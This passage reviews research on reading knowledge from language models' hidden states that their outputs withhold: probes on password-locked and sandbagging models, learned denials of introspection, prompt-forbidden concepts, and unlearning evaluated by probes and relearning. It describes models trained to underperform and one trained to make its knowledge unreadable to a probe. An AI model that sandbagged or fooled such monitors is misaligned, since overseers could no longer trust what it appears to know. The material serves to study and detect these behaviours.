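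Correlated attributes are a more serious problem, as in the earlier example of salary and gambling. The larger Gemma never refused to estimate an occupation's yearly income. Suppose its income estimates correlate at 0.8 with its elicited IQ estimates, and a probe reads only income, with a correlation of 0.9. If the probe's errors are unrelated to the IQ estimates, its predictions will correlate with those estimates at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, about the level the study reports for most attributes. The comparisons do not rule this out, because the model could answer them by judging income.

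Probes can also outperform a model's answers when nobody has trained the model to refuse. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear probe trained on a few dozen examples labeled with real statistics often estimated such statistics better than the language model did in text, particularly the less common ones. A probe outperforming a model's written answers is therefore not by itself evidence of suppression.

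### Facts a model has learned to withhold

Questions with one correct answer avoid the problem of labels. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a technique in which police show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and look for a stronger response to the true one. The model reads a multiple-choice question, and the method records the hidden state at the last token of each option. Dingeto computes the difference between the correct option's state and the mean of the wrong options' states, averaged over questions that the model answers correctly when there is no reason to hide anything.

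If the correct option has the state (2, 1) and the three wrong ones have (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 2), the wrong ones average (0, 1), and subtracting that from the correct state gives a difference of (2, 0). For a new question, the method picks the option whose state lies furthest in the direction of the average difference. With four options, guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Dingeto applied this to versions of Gemma 2 9B that give wrong answers unless the prompt contains a trigger or a password. Other researchers had built two of these versions, one with circuit breaking, which trains a model's hidden states away from their usual values on chosen material.

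| Version of Gemma 2 9B | Correct option identified, withheld answers | Correct option identified, unknown answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer wrongly without a trigger | 85% | 30% |
| Trained to imitate a weaker model | 63% | 34% |
| Locked with a password | 93% | about 30% |
| Locked by circuit breaking | 90% | about 30% |

The method's accuracy was low on questions the model could not answer, so the wording of the options did not give the answers away. After some forms of unlearning, the method did no better than it did on these unknown questions. When the model was prompted to answer wrongly, the correct option was readable only in the middle layers. Accuracy reached 85% at layer 24, then fell near the output towards the level for unknown questions.

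Adding the direction to the tokens of a wrong option made the model choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions of the same size, so the direction can affect the answer. Removing it did not establish that the model needs it.

#### Probes that failed

An earlier probe for two-option questions scored 98.5%, but mostly by reading the model's output. When a lying model picks one of two options, the other must be true, so a probe can succeed by detecting the chosen answer and reversing it. When Dingeto trained this probe on honest answers and tested it on dishonest ones, its accuracy fell to chance. The method based on several options passed the same test.

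Dingeto produced a second failure deliberately, by training a model to answer wrongly without a trigger and to make the correct option unreadable to the probe. The probe's readings fell to the level for questions whose answers the model didn't know, even though the model still answered 71% of questions correctly with the trigger. Anyone relying on the probe would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The study used single training runs for several of its models, so the exact figures in the table may not hold for other runs, but one case is enough to show that a probe can miss knowledge a model still has.

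One kind of probe can also miss a hidden answer even when the model was not trained to evade it. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on eight models with hidden goals. Each answer was followed by a question about whether the model had responded truthfully, and the probes were applied to the hidden states for that question. For a typical model, a randomly chosen lie had about a 90% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. For a model trained to underperform in mathematics, that chance was only 60% to 64% with all four types of probe, and random scores would give 50%. These probes are meant to detect whether an answer is a lie, while Dingeto's method is meant to find the correct option. A model might represent the correct option without representing its own answer as untruthful.

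A probe sometimes finds little because the model has little hidden knowledge to detect. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a task in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a statement about where it ends up, with no clue in the statement itself to whether it is true. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70, compared with 0.59 for a measure based on the model's own output. On paths too long for the model to follow, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54, which the researchers treat as no concealed knowledge. When models wrote their answers freely, ten simple features of the visible text did at least as well as probes.

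*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for predicting whether an answer will be correct. A predictor based on hidden states did 2.4 percentage points better overall than the best predictor based on the prompt, but 2.5 points worse on obscure questions. Both differences are within the variation between test sets.

#### Censorship by developers

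Researchers built most of these models for testing, and how they built them can make the hidden fact easy to find. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), for example, one model has to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The model must represent the word to do this, so training keeps the word in the hidden states. When a developer trains a model to avoid a subject altogether, the training doesn't create the same need to represent the hidden information.

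*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied models whose developers trained them to censor political subjects. Two Qwen3 models often give false answers about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, but sometimes answer correctly. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to generate 960 questions, then tested the models on 90 of the questions that one of the models had answered least accurately. They compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts drawn from an uncensored model.

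Linear probes trained on unrelated true and false statements could detect the models' false answers about censored subjects. The probes were about as accurate as the censored model was when asked to judge its own answers, and that self-judgment came close to the performance of an uncensored model. This is evidence that the models still distinguish truth from falsehood on these subjects. It does not show that a probe could recover a missing name or date, which is harder than flagging a false answer. Casademunt and colleagues also favored questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over questions they always refused, so the test is weaker evidence about facts that never appear in the output.

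### Internal states a model denies

Chat models usually deny having thoughts or internal states, and researchers can test one narrow form of this denial by changing the models' hidden states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to a model's hidden states and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. This result concerns the models' ability to report an artificial change and does not show that they have experiences.

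*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the ability to report inserted concepts through training in Gemma 3 27B and OLMo 3.1 32B. Its main measure is how often the model reports a concept when one has been inserted, minus how often it does so when none has, so a model that says "yes" at random scores zero.

| Model | Stage of training | Detections minus false alarms (percentage points) |
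|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Base | −2.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Final assistant | +38.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | After SFT | −11.5 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | After DPO | +9.8 |

Base Gemma answered "yes" about 40% of the time whether or not there was anything to detect. The final assistant gave no false alarms, and its detection rate ranged from 100% for "garlic" to zero for "silk" and "irony". In one trial with "irony", it denied noticing anything but compared itself to "a character in a philosophical joke", so a concept can apparently influence the text even when the model denies its presence.

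To find out which part of DPO matters, the researchers trained the SFT version of OLMo further on 5,000 pairs of answers. DPO raised the score to +14.4. Training the model to imitate only the preferred answers left the score at −13.5, and randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers gave +0.6. So the ability seems to come from contrasting better answers with worse ones. DPO still worked no matter which single type of data the researchers left out.

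Other parts of post-training seem to hide the ability to detect inserted concepts. When the researchers removed the refusal direction from Gemma and inserted concepts at half the usual strength, detections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. A general tendency to say "yes" would have raised both rates by similar amounts. In OLMo, the same intervention made almost no difference on average at that strength, and the largest gain at any setting was 14.6 points.

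In a second experiment, the researchers used DPO to train five assistants against denial, with about 1,000 pairs in which the preferred answer affirmed some functional counterpart of an internal state and the rejected answer denied it. Detection improved in all five models, and false alarms stayed near zero. Training on emotional language instead mainly produced false alarms, and training on cautious language had no effect. These results support the view that learned denials suppress accurate reports, but they do not identify the stage at which the models learned the denials.

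The denial also has more than one source inside the model. Some features in Gemma's later layers promote the answer "no" by default and weaken when someone inserts a concept. Resetting the most important of these features to their normal activity lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. The pattern was weak in the base model and strong in the assistant, and removing the refusal direction did not eliminate it.

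These findings differ from those on refused answers, where a probe trained on the base model can show that a representation survived chat training. Base Gemma could not reliably report inserted concepts, so post-training apparently created that ability and also made the model less likely to use it.

#### A signal that fades before the output

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, looked for the denied signal at each layer of a 64-layer Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They inserted the concept only while the model processed the first part of a conversation and removed it before asking the question, so any later sign of it had to come from information the model had stored about the earlier text.

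By default, inserting a concept raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the hidden states of earlier layers, to see what the model would have answered if it had stopped at those layers. The difference between trials with and without an inserted concept emerged at about layer 48, peaked around layers 58 to 62 and fell sharply in the last two or three layers. After the model read an explanation of how it might detect such changes, the probability of "yes" in the final output rose to 39.9% with a concept and 0.8% without.

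The controls only partly rule out a simpler explanation, that the inserted vectors affected uncertain answers in general. Inserting a concept barely changed the answers to plain factual questions, but it changed the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on those the model often gets wrong. Asking the model which of nine concepts had been inserted gives better evidence. Its choice carried up to 1.66 bits of information about the right concept, out of a possible 3.17, although it never identified "cats" or "bread".

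The signal also faded near the output in two larger models. In one of them, the explanation lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, so the effect of the prompt does not generalise. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not compare the layers with those of a base model, so the fading could be a trained denial or part of the general loss of detail in the last layers as a model's output narrows to one next token.

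### Concepts that a prompt forbids

A developer can also suppress a concept without changing the weights, by giving an instruction such as "Do not mention white bear". Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, take the example from a psychological experiment in which people told not to think of a white bear thought of it more. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 136 requests, such as describing an arctic environment. Each request had five versions: one leaving the concept out, one asking for it, one forbidding it by name, one forbidding a description of it, and one forbidding something unrelated.

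Probes for the concept responded strongly when the prompt forbade it. At layer 4, using the tokens associated with the concept, the average probe score was 0.88 when the prompt forbade the concept by name, compared with 0.87 when it asked for the concept and 0.07 when it left the concept out. The average was 0.56 when the prompt forbade the concept only by description.

We would expect most of this, because the probe can succeed simply because the model has read the prompt. A prompt that forbids white bears contains the words "white bear", and a description such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" also supplies the concept. In the study of refused answers, by contrast, the neutral sentence did not contain the information the probe was meant to find.

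The last token of the prompt offers a stricter test, since the forbidden words are no longer at that position. Forbidding the concept raised the probe's score there by at most 0.28, at layer 3, and the increase shrank in deeper layers. Asking for the concept kept the score high through the middle and later layers. Across all the tests, scores were generally highest when the prompt asked for a concept, lower when it forbade the concept, and lowest when it left the concept out. Forbidding a concept did not make it stronger than asking for it, contrary to what the psychological effect would predict.

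Lindsey found the same order in Claude models told to write an unrelated sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about a word such as "aquariums". The models represented the word most strongly when told to think about it and less strongly when told not to, but still above the baseline. Lindsey measured this on the tokens of the sentence they wrote, so the result does not simply reflect the word's presence in the instruction.

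The effect on what a model writes is small. Ramnauth and Scassellati found that Llama never used the forbidden words, whereas it used them 10% of the time when the prompt didn't mention the concept. The similarity in meaning between its answers and the forbidden concept rose by only 0.012 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.021). Ramnauth and Scassellati did not alter the hidden states, so they could not tell whether Llama needs the representation to avoid the word or merely retains it from the prompt.

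## What remains readable after a model is trained to forget

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model, not just stop the model from expressing it, as refusal training does. Most of the methods tested don't achieve this. Retraining an unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts often brings back others that were not in the retraining data, so the weights must still have contained them. The evidence that forgotten facts also stay readable in the hidden states is weaker, because most studies did not compare the unlearned model with one that had never learned them.

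### Two ways to make a model forget

One family of methods lowers the probability of the forgotten text. Gradient ascent does this by running pretraining backwards, so that each step raises the loss on the forget set. Gradient difference adds a term for a retain set, which is text the model should still predict well:

loss = −(loss on forget set) + α × (loss on retain set)

The forget term has no lower limit, because the logarithm of a probability can keep falling. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) found that gradient ascent on Pythia-70M, a small language model, lowered the log-probability of memorised texts by 62 per token. But it also raised perplexity on other text (*e* to the power of the average loss per token) from 191 to 10,198, which amounts to destroying the model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) limits the damage by keeping only the part of the DPO loss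 that deals with rejected answers, which pushes an answer's probability down less as that probability falls. Other methods train the model to reply that it doesn't know, or to give wrong answers.

The other family of methods changes the hidden states. In representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), developers choose a random target vector and train a few layers to move the hidden states of dangerous texts towards it. A penalty discourages changes to the hidden states of ordinary texts. In a two-dimensional example, a dangerous text has the state (3, 1), an ordinary text has (1, 4) and the target is (−6, 8). The loss is lowest when the dangerous text's state has moved to (−6, 8) and the ordinary text's state is still (1, 4). The later layers then receive an input unlike anything in pretraining and usually can't turn it into the right answer.

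In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) tried to remove skills from Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned it on 21 tasks with two possible answers per question, then trained it further with answers picked at random. Accuracy fell to 50%, the level of guessing, on one set of reading questions, but was still 86% on a set of easy science questions. Linear probes could separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, even where the model's accuracy had fallen to the level of guessing.

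Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The text used for this training had generic terms in place of those from the books. For easy trivia questions, probes found the right answer as accurately in this model as in the original. All the probes for the 21 tasks, and some of those for Harry Potter, were trained on labelled examples. They could have learned part of the task from those examples, so their success doesn't show how much the models had kept.

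### How an output can hide what a hidden state contains

In September 2026, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues proved in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that a model's output can reveal almost nothing about a fact while its last hidden state still contains it. The theorem concerns a single direction in the space of last hidden states. Moving the state one unit along it changes every token's score. If all the scores rise by the same amount, the softmax leaves the probabilities unchanged. The sensitivity ε measures how far the score changes depart from a common shift. If the scores of three tokens rise by 5.01, 5.00 and 4.99, the common shift is 5 and ε is 0.01.

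The theorem treats the state's position along the direction as a signal μ, which depends on the fact S, plus normally distributed noise with variance τ². It then gives two bounds:

I(S; R) ≥ ½ ln(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ)

Here R is the last hidden state, Z is the next token the model produces, and C is the text so far. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. N(μ) is the entropy power of the signal, which equals the variance for a normal distribution.

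Suppose the signal is normally distributed with variance 9, the noise has variance 1 and the sensitivity is 0.01. The hidden state then contains at least ½ ln 10 = 1.15 nats of information about the fact, while the next token contains at most 0.0001 × 9 = 0.0009 nats.

The lower bound uses only the position along the direction. The variance of this position is 9 + 1 = 10 for someone who doesn't know the fact and 1 for someone who does. For normal distributions, the information is half the logarithm of the ratio of these variances, and the full hidden state contains at least as much. The upper bound comes from comparing two versions of the fact. If their signals differ by 3, their scores differ by at most 0.03 after the common shift cancels, and the divergence between the two sets of token probabilities is at most half the square of that, or 0.00045. Averaging over random pairs of versions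 gives the upper bound ε² Var(μ), because the average squared difference in signal is twice the variance.

The noise and the signal come from the layers below, and the sensitivity comes from the unembedding. Training could therefore bring the upper bound close to zero by changing only the unembedding, without reducing the information in the hidden state.

The theorem proves that such a model can exist, but not that unlearning produces one. The paper reports no measurement of the sensitivity in an unlearned model. The proof assumes noise that is independent of both the fact and the text, which can't hold exactly in a transformer because the text determines the hidden state. The upper bound applies to a single token. For 1,000 independent samples of that token, the same argument gives an upper bound of 0.9 nats, and a reader who can see the exact scores might learn more.

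### Probes that write out the answer

Reisizadeh and colleagues fitted a generative probe to each layer of several unlearned models. They initialized each probe as a copy of the model's unembedding, trained it on 80% of the questions and answers in the forget set, and tested it on the remaining 20%.

| Benchmark | Material to forget | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 400 questions about 20 invented authors | Llama 3.2 1B | Whether the answer implies the true one |
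| MUSE-News | 100 news passages and 100 questions | Llama 2 7B | Overlap with the true text |
| WMDP-Bio | Questions on dangerous biology | Zephyr 7B | Grade from 1 to 4 by another language model |

On TOFU, the probes recovered more than the output showed for almost every method. On the MUSE passages, three methods lowered the output score from 56.3 to 0.3 or less, but the probes still recovered parts of the text from several layers. Unlearning was much less complete on the MUSE questions, where the unlearned models' answers scored between 38.7 and 53.4, compared with 63.7 for the original model. Probes in the last layers scored higher than the unlearned models' answers. For one question, three unlearned models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but the probes at layer 28 of all three gave the correct answer, 2005.

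This example doesn't fit the theorem perfectly, because the theorem is about the last hidden state and its unembedding. Information that is readable at layer 28 may be missing from the output because later layers cancel it.

How well RMU appears to remove WMDP knowledge depends on the test. On multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score about 25%, the RMU model scored 31.2%, while models trained with two output-based methods scored 41.6% and 42.5%. Linear probes that choose between the options also did poorly on the RMU model's hidden states. But the generative probes recovered more from the RMU model than from models trained with the other methods.

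A method only has to disturb the ranking of four options at one position to defeat a multiple-choice probe. A generative probe reads a new hidden state for every token it writes, and each state also reflects the answer so far. It is also far larger, since a probe for four options needs about 16,000 weights in a model of this size, while one that scores 32,000 tokens needs 131 million. Its grading also gives partial credit for related but incomplete answers. The difference in results is probably not because the information is non-linear, since a generative probe is itself essentially linear at each step.

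A probe this large needs strong controls, and the study lacks two. One is a test of its probes on a model that had never seen the forgotten material. This test would have been easy to run on TOFU, because the authors in that dataset are invented and the model had learned about them in an earlier fine-tuning stage. The study could have used the same model without that stage.

The other problem is that the paper splits the forget set by question and does not mention keeping all the questions about an author in the same part of the split. If the split was random, the probe trained on about 16 answers about each author in the test set, which could have helped it guess the rest. The experiment shows that a probe trained on most of the forgotten answers can produce others, but it does not show how much of that information the hidden states contained.

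### What a model that never saw the material can do

Image classifiers show how much this control matters. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) made classifiers forget one class of images, then fitted linear probes to the last hidden layer using images of every class. They also trained new classifiers from scratch without that class. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten class for two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

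| Classifier | Output, CIFAR-10 | Probe, CIFAR-10 | Output, CIFAR-100 | Probe, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 94% | 74% | 75% |
| Trained from scratch without the class | 0% | 77% | 0% | 85% |
| Random labels | 0% | 92% | 0% | 79% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0% | 67% | 0% | 67% |
| SCRUB (imitates the original except on the forgotten class) | 0% | 75% | 0% | 72% |

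The probes recognised 77% and 85% of images from a class that the networks had never trained on. Features that separate cats from trucks also help separate dogs from both, so a probe trained on labelled pictures of dogs can learn to recognise them even if the network never trained on dogs.

Compared with this baseline, unlearning with random labels left clear traces of the class on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100, and the last two methods left none that the probe could detect on either dataset. The hidden features of unlearned classifiers remain highly informative, as Gao and colleagues say, but so do those of networks that never learned the class. Without the retrained network for comparison, all of the unlearned classifiers would seem to have kept most of what they were supposed to forget.

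### A probe for memorised text

Rupa and Andy designed a probe that can't succeed by learning the forgotten text. They collected passages that Pythia-70M can recite, such as the opening of the MIT software licence, and wrote a paraphrase of each in the same style. They trained a linear probe to separate the originals from the paraphrases, leaving out one pair at a time, and tested it on that pair, so it has to detect something that memorised texts have in common. Its success is evidence only that the model still processes a passage as familiar, because the probe does not recover the wording.

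Part of the signal doesn't depend on memory. After the researchers subtracted the accuracy of a probe that separated two sets of unmemorised paraphrases, the signal averaged 0.32 across layers in the trained model and 0.19 in a copy with random weights. The two models differed most in the deeper layers, where the signal grew in the trained model and vanished in the random one.

The results for Pythia-70M after unlearning are hard to interpret. At the last layer, the probe's accuracy was 0.929 for the original model, stayed the same after gradient ascent, NPO and training to say "I don't know", and fell to 0.857 after RMU. But a probe with shuffled labels, scored at the best of five layers, reached 0.929 or more 5% of the time. The 5% threshold for a single layer should be somewhat lower, but with about seven pairs of texts, the experiment can't reliably distinguish surviving memory from chance.

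A much smaller transformer, with 0.8 million parameters and nine memorised strings, gives clearer evidence. The researchers trained it to imitate a second network that had seen the same prompts but never with a fixed continuation. Its probability of reciting a string fell from 0.98 to 0.00003, and its predictions on other text were as good as before. The probe still scored 0.922, compared with at most 0.661 on the network that had never memorised anything. Editing the weights that store the strings also suppressed the recitation and left the probe at 1.000. So a model can behave like one that never memorised a text and still have different hidden states.

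### Relearning tests

A probe can only detect information that is present in the hidden states it examines. The weights can also hold a fact that does not appear in those states, and relearning tests check for such facts by training the model again.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) define a fact as removed when the mutual information between it and the model's weights is zero. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after perfect unlearning of that date should be the same, apart from random variation in training.

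Nobody can calculate whether a large model's weights still contain the facts it was trained to forget, so researchers use an indirect test. They make the model unlearn five groups of facts, chosen so that knowing one group doesn't help it infer another. Then they retrain it on 628 facts from four of the groups and test it on the 157 in the fifth. Seeing the year of one event doesn't teach a model the year of another, but it can undo a general tendency to withhold years. If accuracy on the fifth group recovers, the weights must still have contained those answers after unlearning.

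They applied this test to Llama 3 8B after unlearning with gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers. The facts covered the dates of events, general exam subjects and hazardous science, all of which the model had learned about in pretraining. In every case, the unlearned model reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. Guessing inflates this figure a little. If the original scores 80% on questions with four options, a model that had lost everything would still get 25% by guessing, which is 31% of the original's accuracy.

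The result was different for invented birthdays, which the model had learned in a separate fine-tuning stage. RMU again left most of them recoverable, but after the other two methods, retraining brought the model to less than 35% of the original's accuracy. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored 31.2% after the same retraining, so these two methods may have removed nearly all of them. Rupa and Andy found a similar contrast with their probe, which did no better than guessing on a text they had added to Pythia-70M by fine-tuning. TOFU also relies on facts added by fine-tuning, so it may make unlearning look more effective than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

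#### What fast relearning proves

If the retraining text contains the facts being tested, the model may simply be learning them again. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, warn that some evaluations add so much new information to the model that they hide how well the unlearning worked. The relearning results for MUSE may be a case of this. After 75 training steps on a small part of the forget set, one unlearned model's score for reciting the news passages rose from 13.9 to 78.9. The original model had scored only 56.3, so recovery alone can't explain the whole increase.

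The same problem affects other impressive results. The model that had forgotten Harry Potter came close to the original after training on 8,000 sentences from the Harry Potter books themselves. In Rupa and Andy's small transformer, a secret returned after one training step on the secret itself, but they did not measure how many steps a network that had never learned it would need. When they trained on related text without the secret, the secret's probability stayed below 0.3% for all 50 steps.

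In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues retrained image classifiers only on the images they were supposed to remember, so the retraining data could not teach them the forgotten ones. Accuracy on the forgotten images still rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. A classifier trained from scratch without those images stayed at 50% after the same retraining. With both of these controls, fast relearning proves that the weights kept the information.

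Slow relearning is much less conclusive than fast relearning, because some unlearning methods deliberately make a model hard to fine-tune. Deeb and Roger overcame one such method by trying more learning rates. Their own test could also miss facts if a method hid each one in a different part of the network, because retraining on some of them might not uncover the rest.

#### Why unrelated training can bring a fact back

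Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied unlearning in two-layer networks small enough for researchers to read the weights directly. They trained each network to detect several combinations of inputs, then made it forget one. Gradient ascent did this while hardly changing the direction of the weights, which stayed within a cosine distance of 0.002 from the original.

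The researchers then trained the networks only on the other combinations. Within 60 passes through the data, 46% of the networks could detect the forgotten combination again. The figure was 83% for networks made to forget by another method, which subtracts the weight changes that training on the combination would cause. In these recoveries, the weights moved almost straight back towards their original values, whereas random drift would probably have moved them largely in other directions. The researchers suggest that the combinations share features, so training on some of them restores features the others need.

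### What removal would take

The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) lists guarantees of forgetting as an open problem. Guarantees exist for narrower goals, such as making one known concept unreadable to linear probes.

#### Linear erasure

LEACE, a method for linear erasure, makes the average hidden state the same for every value of a concept while changing the states as little as possible. Suppose two French texts have the states (4, 1) and (2, 3), and two English texts have (0, 1) and (−2, 3). The sum of the coordinates minus 3 is 2 for both French texts and −2 for both English ones. Subtracting this number from the first coordinate moves each pair of texts to (2, 1) and (0, 3), and the total squared distance moved is 16. Replacing every text's first coordinate with the average over all four texts would also make the group averages equal, but the total would be 20.

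Equal averages guarantee linear erasure, as long as new texts resemble those used for the calculation. In this example, non-linear predictors can't identify the language either, but that isn't true in general. The guarantee also requires someone to define and label the concept in advance, as Rupa and Andy point out. That is realistic for the language of a text, but much less so for everything a model knows about 20 authors.

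Erasing a concept at one layer may not change the model's output. When Rupa and Andy removed their probe's direction from the fourth of Pythia-70M's six layers, most of the signal disappeared there, but part of it returned by the last layer. The model still reproduced the texts, and the probability of each token fell by at most about 11%. Removing more directions can make a model worse at predicting text. In their small transformer with edited weights, they had to remove 30 directions at every layer to lower the probe's score from 1.000 to 0.656, about the level of the network that had never memorised the strings. This raised perplexity from 1.9 to 8.7.

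A related method weakens a direction and then trains the model to behave the same way without the intervention. Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, find a direction for a person by comparing prompts about that person with prompts about others. In Llama 3.1 8B, indirect questions that used, for example, an alias or a description recovered information in 64% of cases before unlearning and 20% afterwards. The method worked less well in a 3-billion-parameter Llama, which stopped naming the people altogether, while the probability of words associated with them tripled in the first ten tokens. Mahmood and colleagues do not claim that the method guarantees deletion.

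#### Training against a probe

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose a loss that also penalises whatever a generative probe can recover:

loss = forget loss + α × retain loss − β × average loss of the best probes

In a method called PARS, probes attached to four layers predict the forgotten text, and the model is trained to make their predictions worse. In the example with the answer 2005, the probe on the PARS model produced nonsense about Silicon Valley.

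The gains on the benchmarks are moderate, and smaller than several of the percentages in the paper's text suggest.

| Test (lower is better) | Original | Best other method | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, correct answers | 26.7 | 15.6 | 13.0 |
| TOFU, correct at least once in 64 attempts | 84.3 | 75.9 | 73.7 |
| TOFU, correct after relearning | – | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| MUSE, recitation after relearning | – | 39.5 | 26.8 |
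| MUSE, questions after relearning | – | 49.5 | 45.3 |

PARS clearly made the MUSE passages harder to relearn, but it only tied with NPO on relearning TOFU. Given 64 attempts, the model still produced the right TOFU answer about 74% of the time. Training with PARS took two hours longer than with NPO on both benchmarks and needed an estimated 15% to 50% more memory.

More seriously, a model may learn to defeat one probe without losing the information, as Dingeto's deliberately evasive model did. This also happened with Rupa and Andy's method, which trains a model to shrink the difference between memorised texts and paraphrases along the probe's direction. The method suppressed recitation in Pythia-70M with a fairly small rise in perplexity, from 191 to 216. A new probe at the last layer then got every answer wrong, so reversing its answers would make them all right. Training had flipped the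 signal without removing it, although 0% accuracy could be mistaken for total erasure.

They therefore recommend reporting a probe's accuracy or the accuracy of its reversed answers, whichever is higher. Even with this correction, a probe that averaged the hidden states over all tokens, instead of reading only the last one, scored 0.91 to 0.96 in the middle layers. Training against averaged states lowered this to about 0.55, which is no better than chance, but the best non-linear probe still reached 0.79 at one of these layers.

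#### Filtering the pretraining data

If no document in the training text states or implies a fact, the weights can't depend on it. So if a filter catches every relevant document before pretraining, it meets Deeb and Roger's definition of removal without any test of the finished model. The best evidence comes from the classifiers trained from scratch, which failed to recognise the missing class and still did not recognise the missing examples after further training on other images.

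Filtering does not remove what a model can infer from other material. Probes on the retrained classifiers still recognised most images of the missing class, and word embeddings still captured the order of the months after the direct evidence for it was removed. A developer who filters out instructions for a dangerous procedure may still produce a model that can assemble them from ordinary chemistry. Filtering out the ordinary chemistry too would remove useful knowledge from the model.

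The main drawback of filtering is the pretraining it requires. The smaller Olmo 3 trained on about six trillion tokens, while the unlearning runs for PARS took a few hours. Deeb and Roger consider it impractical to filter the data and repeat pretraining for an existing model. Developers also have to decide what to leave out before they train, so filtering can't help with later deletion requests.

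Distillation into a new network might be a substitute that needs less compute. In Kodama and colleagues' experiments, a student network learned only from the material it was allowed to keep. Its weights were unrelated to the original's, and training on the other combinations never brought back the forgotten one. Rupa and Andy's distilled network started from the weights of the model that had memorised the text, and it kept traces of that text. The comparison suggests that the student needs fresh weights, but both experiments used tiny networks. Kodama's students also failed to learn the forgotten combination when the retraining data included it, so it may have stayed forgotten partly because the students had difficulty learning anything new.
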